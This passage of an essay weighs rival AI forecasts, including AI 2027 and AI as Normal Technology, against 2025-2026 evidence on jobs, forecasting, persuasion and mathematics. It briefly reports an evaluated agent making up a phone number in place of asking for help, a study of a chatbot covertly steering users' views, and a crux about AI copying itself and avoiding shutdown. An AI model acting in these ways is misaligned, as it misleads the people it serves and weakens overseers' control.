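The gap between the groups on the main estimate shrank by about a fifth, but only partly because of the arguments. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately.

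One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average, or by about 5 percent. An individual's estimate could still move much further. In one of the report's examples, a person's estimate starts at 25 percent and drops to 6.2 percent if a certain event happens, but rises to 29.7 percent if it doesn't. The event has only a 20 percent chance, so the estimate will most likely move by less than five points.

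The groups also had different cruxes. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Many commonly debated questions, including AI's near-term economic effects, were weak cruxes.

Comparing dates and growth rates may not settle the argument over AI 2027. The sceptics and the worried group both expected AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work this century, yet their final estimates of the probability of catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than 150. They disagreed much more about what happens after AI becomes that capable. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that humans wiped out many large, less intelligent animals on most continents.

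The sample was small, and the institute had chosen people because they disagreed strongly, so other groups might converge more. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), has since appeared in *Risk Analysis*. Superforecasters and experts also argued about the same risks in the institute's larger 2022 tournament. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the superforecasters gave only a 9.7 percent chance to AI test results that later occurred. That is a good reason to trust them less about AI's abilities, but it bears less directly on their estimates of catastrophe, since questions about abilities were often weak cruxes.

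### What vivid detail does to probabilities

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with 115 participants in a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The average estimates were about 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent, about three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together.

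Showing people both descriptions at once doesn't reliably prevent the mistake. In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman told students about Linda, a woman who had cared deeply about social justice at university. When asked to choose between the two descriptions, 85 percent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller.

A reader of AI 2027 may make the same mistake about a theft of model weights followed by an arms race. Readers of the gradual stories may make it too, because L Rudolf L's explanation of why managers avoid firing people also makes the later events feel more likely.

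Paul Schoemaker suggested using this weakness to correct another, overconfidence in a single forecast. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), he reported experiments in which people who considered several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. A convincing story about a plateau could make that possibility feel real to someone who has only imagined fast progress.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked experts to work through different possible futures for countries such as Canada. Imagining each future in detail made it seem more likely, so the experts gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this because they could find something plausible in every story.

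If the outcomes don't overlap, adding up their probabilities can catch the error. Suppose a reader gives strong AGI a 35 percent chance of arriving before 2030, a 50 percent chance of arriving between 2030 and 2045, and a 40 percent chance of arriving later or never. These add up to 125 percent, so at least one has to come down. Dividing each by 1.25 gives 28, 40 and 32 percent. This check doesn't work on AI 2027, normal technology and gradual disempowerment as they stand, because people could lose power gradually in a world where AI spreads slowly.

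### How readers respond to stories about AI

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people read AI 2027 alongside a competing scenario and then tried to identify how the two differ. The closest studies usually measure whether a text makes readers more worried.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each a short reading. One was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of rapid near-term AI progress. Another was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. No reading changed the experts' beliefs by a statistically significant amount, but only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per reading, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

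Field also found that the experts' beliefs fell into two sets. Some saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, while others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own. People committed to a whole set of beliefs may judge a scenario by whether it fits them, which would limit how much a single reading can help.

Newcomers' views seem easier to change. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk before and after it took place. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a co-author of the study, argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimated probability of an AI catastrophe rose from 50.5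 to 56.9 percent.

Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Before the event, people's estimates had not depended noticeably on how much they knew, but afterwards the better informed tended to give lower ones. So an event with both arguments and counterarguments produced a new disagreement in the audience, though the survey can't show which arguments caused it. The audience also may not be representative, since they had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

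Larger experiments suggest that short texts change some attitudes but not others. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, political scientists at the University of Zurich showed news headlines to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present problems such as bias. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey in which some people read that human-level AI could arrive within a few years. They expected automation somewhat sooner, but their views on policy hardly changed.

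A story may also make an event feel close without changing what people want to do about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had some participants write a story, with AI's help, about how a future event would affect their own lives. Others read a human expert's story on the same subject. Compared with reading the expert's story, writing a personal one made cuts in science funding and a cyberattack on satellites feel closer by nearly the same amount, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. It raised support for action by 0.54 standard deviations on satellites but only 0.16 on science funding. Neither subject was AI risk, but the difference shows why a strong reaction to a scenario is poor evidence that it has changed the reader's opinion.

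*Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) compared paired AI stories for a different purpose. It used a language model to write stories of about 300 words about AI harming the news media around 2029. Each harm had one version without a European transparency rule and one with it, and readers rated how serious and plausible the outcomes were. A similar test of AI 2027 could change one assumption at a time, for example by keeping the research speed-up but letting several companies stay level with each other. Readers would say which change altered their view of the ending, and researchers could compare their answers with those of people who had read only an argument.

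### Should everyone have to write a scenario?

The AI 2027 team considers it a weakness that *AI as Normal Technology* lacks concrete scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide on AI as Normal Technology that forecasting of this kind is "only a meaningful activity within their worldview", meaning the AI 2027 team's. If political choices matter as much as Narayanan and Kapoor think, a scenario set in 2035 mostly reflects the choices its author imagined. Writing one could also make their position look more like AI 2027 than it is.

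People usually argue that disagreements stay hidden when no one will write a scenario. Two people can both say that institutions will slow AI down while one means three years and the other fifty, and they would discover this if they had to write a scenario with dates.

People on either side can make specific predictions without inventing elections and wars. For example, someone could predict that five years after AI agents reliably do most of an accountant's work, fewer than a third of accounting firms will have reorganised around them. This tests what Narayanan and Kapoor say about diffusion without giving a date for the technology. They have already made some predictions of this sort, including that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Their refusal to write a story about 2045 is reasonable, but they should still say how long they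 expect diffusion to take once a given ability exists.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather people measured the present better. They point out that the two sides disagree even about things anyone can observe now, such as how fast AI is spreading. They also doubt that people would necessarily know afterwards whether someone had built AGI. If they couldn't tell, a forecast of its date might never be clearly right or wrong.

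### Measuring AI on real tasks

The joint statement identifies one disagreement that people can investigate now. Both teams accept that AI does better on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, than at real work, but they disagree about how much better. The AI 2027 team treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own research, while Narayanan and Kapoor think high scores are weak evidence that AI can do the job.

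*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to study this gap. An open-world evaluation gives an AI agent a task that would take a person days or weeks, usually in a real setting, and researchers then examine in detail what the agent did. The paper's 18 authors include Narayanan, staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who helped organise the CSET workshop. None of the 18 is from the AI 2027 team.

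Benchmarks can overstate the abilities of models trained on similar problems, but they can also understate what AI can do, for example when an agent fails only because a website requires it to prove that it is human. In an open-world evaluation, a person can remove such an obstacle, as long as the researchers record the intervention.

For their first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the other steps, such as privacy policies, forms and Apple's review. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but only once because of an agent error, when it forgot where to find its login details. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and checking for Apple's decision cost about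 $975.

The agent's logs showed behavior that the final result did not. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for help. It also found a cheaper way to check for Apple's decision, without anyone telling it to. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for inspecting logs more generally, on the grounds that an agent's safety and reliability depend on how it reaches a result.

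Each side could find support in the app test. People who expect fast progress would emphasise that an AI completed a messy task with almost no help. But the process took ten days because Apple's review took that long, and this is the kind of outside bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that fails 95 percent of the time could still succeed on its first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such tests are better for showing what an agent can do than for ranking agents. They see the tests as an early warning, because something an agent can do once under good conditions may soon become common.

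Independent evaluators are important because companies run many of these tests on their own products. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Narayanan and four colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google had released neither the code nor the logs, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied an existing system.

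People can disagree about what a result means even when it is well documented. Carlini, who drafted the joint statement, used a team of Claude agents to build a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The experiment cost about $20,000. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics thought the compiler fell short of what a good engineer would have produced. They were judging the same program by different standards. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state before a test what a success would show. They plan to apply the method to the automation of AI research, where the two teams would have to agree on such a standard before the result could change anyone's mind.

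## How have the slow-change forecasts fared in 2025 and 2026?

A prediction can test a view only if it has a date or describes something observable, and only if the rival view expected something else. For example, American unemployment below 5 percent in the spring of 2026 fits the slow-change view and AI 2027 equally well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their original essay that they had tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. Their most specific predictions are about forecasting and persuasion. Other dated predictions come from the two teams' joint statement, economists and the stories of gradual change.

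The table gives verdicts as of early December 2026. "Too early" means that the prediction's date hasn't come or that nobody has tested it properly.

| Who made it | Prediction | Who expected otherwise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting world events | Alexander | Too early |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI won't clearly beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest | Alexander | Mixed |
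| Acemoglu | AI raises productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years | Aghion and Bunel | Too early |
| Joint statement | AI could match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Anyone who expected progress to stall | Too early |
| Joint statement | AI may still be unreliable at routine errands at the end of 2029 | AI companies | Too early |
| Joint statement | AI can't independently discover new science in early 2029 | AI companies | Failed, at least in mathematics |
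| L Rudolf L | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026 | Both teams behind the joint statement | Borne out |
| L Rudolf L | Companies almost stop hiring new programmers in 2026 but fire few people | People who expected quick mass lay-offs | Mixed |
| L Rudolf L | Disappointment with AI helps to bring share prices down in late 2026 | Investors | Mixed |
| L Rudolf L | OpenAI puts little effort into using AI for its own research | The AI 2027 team | Failed |

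### Growth, jobs and hours of use

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November. Consumer spending and investment in AI infrastructure both contributed. But building a datacenter adds to output even if nobody later finds a good use for it, so growth is a poor guide to how far AI has spread.

Output per hour of work is a better guide. It grew 2.1 percent over a year, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the 1988 to 2022 average of about 1.9 percent. It would probably be higher if AI had already reorganised much of the economy.

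International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 with a share below half. Gradual disempowerment would produce a fall like this, but so would an ordinary investment boom.

Ordinary growth and low unemployment don't count in Narayanan and Kapoor's favour, because AI 2027 forecast much the same for this stage. Lifland said in an interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), that the story's upheaval begins only in 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look much like 2025, so next year's figures will be a better test. A year without upheaval would still be only modest evidence for them, because Kokotajlo and Lifland now think AI is more likely than not to fall short of fully automating coding before 2028.

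Surveys of working hours are more useful for judging diffusion. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports results from a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent.

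Many people use AI a little. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, but in only 40 percent do at least half use it. Surveys also differ on how many workers use it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in a Federal Reserve survey from October 2025, only one in four workers had used generative AI on the job.

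If the share of assisted hours keeps rising by about 0.3 percentage points a quarter, it will reach 20 percent in about 11 years. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will get there in less than five. Two years of data are not enough to tell which path it will follow, and Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that change will take decades depends on the slower one.

AI use is growing faster in some occupations. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, estimate that the share of work hours assisted by generative AI among life, physical and social scientists was 3.9 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 10.1 percent a year later. The series is noisy, with a share of 12.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026, but the share still more than doubled over the year, much faster than the national trend.

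Acemoglu's estimate looks low against results from the same survey project. He expected firms to use AI for 4.6 percent of work within ten years and to save 27 percent of labour costs on that work, or about 1.2 percent of all labour costs (0.046 × 0.27). *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that AI was already saving workers 2.2 percent of their hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier. If people had used all the extra time to produce more, this one-year rise would have added about half a percentage point to productivity growth.

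The time savings that workers report may not have raised output. Workers estimate these savings themselves, and someone who finishes a report early may not use the spare time for more work. Productivity growth is near its usual rate, which gives no sign of a large boost, although something else could be holding it down. Acemoglu's figure also covers a decade, so it is too early to judge it.

### Can AI forecast better than trained people?

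Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They think such tasks have a high "irreducible error", because the outcome depends partly on chance and people are already close to the best possible performance. Huge amounts of calculation give computers a decisive advantage in chess, but AI as Normal Technology argues that forecasting doesn't reward calculation in this way, so a good team with simple tools can get nearly all the achievable accuracy.

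Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in the summer of 2026, treats forecasting as an excellent test case. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and stops there, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too, including research. If it keeps improving, people should expect the same in other skills. Alexander expects a decisive answer within two years.

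The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A person who gives a 70 percent chance to an event that happens scores 0.09 on that question.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly sooner than projected, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the scores of several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable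 from the superforecasters', and that this looked more like a tie than an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the human score comes from a single round in 2024. AI has kept improving since then, while the human forecasters have had no chance to improve their score. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026, which should show how much this matters.

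Another problem is that forecasters see the market's price on the questions ForecastBench takes from prediction markets, so anyone who copies it will do fairly well. By August 11, 2026, the benchmark had tested 527 human and AI forecasters. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that 442 of them did worse than the price they had seen and none clearly beat it. AI and superforecasters may therefore be level on these questions partly because neither adds much information to the market price.

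Live contests compare bots with current human forecasts instead of a frozen human score. *AI Forecasting in 2026* shows that professional forecasters beat bots in four consecutive quarters of contests on the forecasting website Metaculus, up to mid-2025. Their lead grew from about 11 points to 20, though in one quarter it was small enough to be due to chance. The bots have since caught up a good deal. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, with about fifty questions, humans came first and second and an AI built by the company Preseen came third. Alexander estimated that the best bots scored about 31 on Metaculus's scale and the top professionals 36. At the bots' usual pace of 0.9 points a month, that gap would close in about six months.

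AI has no clear advantage over humans at forecasting yet, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But people who expect AI to pull far ahead also expected it to reach human level at about this time. The two views differ on whether the scores will now flatten. Many tournament questions also have nothing to do with elections or wars, the kind of question Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, so a win for the bots would need to be checked on those subjects.

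The low price of AI forecasts may matter sooner than their accuracy. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes, whereas a team of human superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and need weeks. Even if AI never becomes more accurate than superforecasters, people could start using good forecasts for decisions that wouldn't justify hiring a team.

### Can it persuade better?

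Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* in June 2026. They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion.

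It refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction only if giving to charity is against the giver's interest. Giving costs money, but many people are glad afterwards that they gave. A clearer test would have AI and trained humans compete to talk volunteers into small choices the volunteers had said in advance they would regret.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied slower, hidden influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 21 points.

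The experiment measured opinions rather than actions that require sacrifice, so it doesn't settle the prediction either. It counts against scenarios in which today's chatbots gradually steer people who don't know anyone is trying to persuade them. Open persuasion looks much more powerful, but people can see it happening.

### What both teams expected

Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 team all signed the predictions in the joint statement, so a wrong prediction can show that both teams were too cautious, but not that one team forecast better than the other. Lifland and colleagues published the statement in November 2025, when major AI companies were saying they would automate AI research and reach superintelligence by 2027 or 2028.

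According to the statement, a single AI system could by 2027 or 2028 outscore experts in their own fields on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Progress so far has been fast. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, the best model scored 8 percent in early 2025. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent with tools. The prediction is a safe one, though, because it only calls the outcome possible and would not be proved wrong if the outcome never happened.

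Scores like these rule out the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario, in which a shortage of data has stalled progress by 2026. The think tank offered it as one of five possible futures, so the miss counts against the scenario more than against the think tank's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor never predicted a stall.

Both teams also said they would not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website as reliably as a human travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book London by accident. The AI 2027 team thinks developers will fix such failures plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer. They also expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI, one of the few long-range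 dates they have given.

In tests published in November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a datacenter. In research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. A gap this large between models with similar benchmark scores supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that benchmarks are a weak guide to performance on the job.

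But Epoch AI's work is much harder than booking a flight, and an AI could fail at it while still handling errands well. The result makes it more plausible that reliability will remain a problem for some time, but it doesn't directly test the statement's prediction for 2029.

The clearest miss was in mathematics. The statement said that in early 2029 AI would not be able to discover new science independently. Six months later, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but was highly unlikely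 to be found by brute force.

In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI also released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier described that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size, and many researchers had expected it to be 2. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and outside researchers have re-proved the faster multiplication method.

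Few people reading the statement in November 2025 would have thought it allowed for AI disproving an 80-year-old conjecture the following spring. On this subject both teams expected slower progress than occurred, and the companies' forecasts look better than theirs. A defender of the statement could reply, with some force, that mathematics isn't science or that people still chose the problems. Proofs don't require a laboratory, and Narayanan has since made an exception for mathematics because computers can check the results. The prediction might still hold for biology or chemistry, where AI has to wait for experiments.

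### The first two years of *A History of the Future*

L Rudolf L did expect something of the kind. In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, Google DeepMind uses AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems almost entirely in 2025 or 2026. These are seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carried a million-dollar prize. The solution worsens the existential crisis among doctoral students in mathematics but has little other immediate effect. This prediction is the story's most impressive success so far, and it shows that an author can expect slow social change without expecting AI's abilities to grow slowly.

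In the story, AI is also better than the average doctor by 2026 at the parts of the job that need only knowledge and reasoning, while AI appointments are still at the trial stage. The first part of that forecast looks right. In a study that Microsoft published in October 2026, its AI system and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On fairly typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80 percent of the time and the physicians 47 percent. Because the cases were simulated, the study doesn't show how the AI would do with a real patient who is frightened and leaves out important details.

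Some of the story's entries don't count in its favor. It describes the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 alarming American business in early 2025, but this had already happened when L Rudolf L posted it that February. Other entries are impossible to check, such as the claim that by 2026 the world writes more code in a week than it did in all of 2020. The story correctly has open models staying within a year of the best closed ones, but AI 2027 has a similar gap between its leading American and Chinese companies, so this match doesn't favor either forecast.

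The prediction about programmers is harder to grade. In the story, companies almost stop hiring new programmers in 2026 but fire few. Business Standard reported that undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 percent that autumn, and press coverage linked the drop to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. But enrolment reflects what students expect from the job market, and a shortage of entry-level jobs is much less severe than an almost complete stop in hiring.

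Share prices had also fallen by late November, when the Bank of England warned about the financial risks of AI borrowing, according to Reuters. The scenario puts a market correction near the end of 2026, so its timing was good. But in the scenario, the fall is partly due to a flagship model proving unreliable. The Bank was more worried about debt, and thought prices still looked "stretched" on some measures.

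L Rudolf L did worse on how AI companies would use their own models. In the story, Anthropic builds a large internal team of AI assistants, while OpenAI has nothing comparable because it believes less in recursive self-improvement. In reality, by August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using about three working days of agent time for every day of human work. The story's forecast for Anthropic may be more accurate. In it, AI raises staff productivity by 60 percent by mid-2026. One outside researcher estimated 70 percent for AI research staff, though Anthropic's own employees reported far larger gains in coding.

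### How has AI 2027 done?

The AI 2027 team grades its own predictions, which calls for some caution, but it also publishes its misses. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the story's pace. Counting all 15 measurable predictions equally gives an average of 75 percent, but seven of them were about computing power, and most of those measures had grown on schedule. The team preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate the result.

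AI 2027's worst miss in 2025 was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well AI fixes real software problems. AI 2027 predicted that scores would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of the year, but the best model reached 74.5 percent, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. The leading American companies were also closer together than in the scenario, at zero to two months apart instead of three to nine.

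Revenue, however, beat forecasts. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, against the $18 billion that AI 2027 had predicted. Participants in a separate forecasting survey also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, but they predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual combined revenue. Higher than expected spending on models that scored lower than expected on this test fits poorly with the normal technology view, which expects abilities to advance faster than use. But much of the money may have come from a few enthusiastic groups, such as programmers, so the revenue is still compatible with slow diffusion elsewhere.

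In an update later in 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70 and 90 percent of the story's pace. It thought the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The section on the middle of the year was less accurate, because China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects or given overwhelming priority to acquiring chips. The public also paid less attention to AI than the story predicted, at least according to the survey the team had chosen as its measure. In the story, the leading company had better security by then than real companies do.

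An essayist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted that AI 2027 would look too fast, and so far that has been right, though not by much. If the scenario's first two years took 25 percent longer, the delay would be about six months. Only a much longer delay would support the slow-change forecasts that reject AI 2027 altogether, and the scenario's decisive period is set in 2027.

### When do its authors now expect strong AGI?

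The authors' forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. Their recent forecasts focus on an "automated coder", an AI so good that its company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An automated coder would normally arrive before strong AGI. The table gives the published medians.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
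|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |

In 2025, forecasters who had reason to defend their dates moved them two to four years later, which was some evidence for the slow view. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed part of that delay. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work, which is close to strong AGI, moved about a year and a half earlier because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. The length of task that AI could complete, measured by how long a person would need, now seemed to double about every four months instead of every five and a half.

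The later update brought the dates forward slightly again. It gives three estimates of when an automated coder will arrive, based on the length of tasks, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo prefers the last. He thinks AI makes programmers at leading companies about twice as fast, and that the gain over their normal speed doubles every five months. An automated coder would mean a speed-up of about 20 times, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which is spring 2028 if counted from mid-2026.

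The result is sensitive to the starting point, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the present speed-up is 1.04 times, the low end of a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards. From that starting point, the same calculation gives 44 months, which leads to early 2030. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and the team admits that it may have unconsciously favoured answers it already believed.

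The newest forecasts are also narrower, because they assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The earlier ones were unclear about this. A law that delayed strong AGI by five years would not count against the newest forecasts. In that case, forecasters who expect institutions to hold AI back would have been right about the date, and the AI 2027 team could still have been right about the technology.
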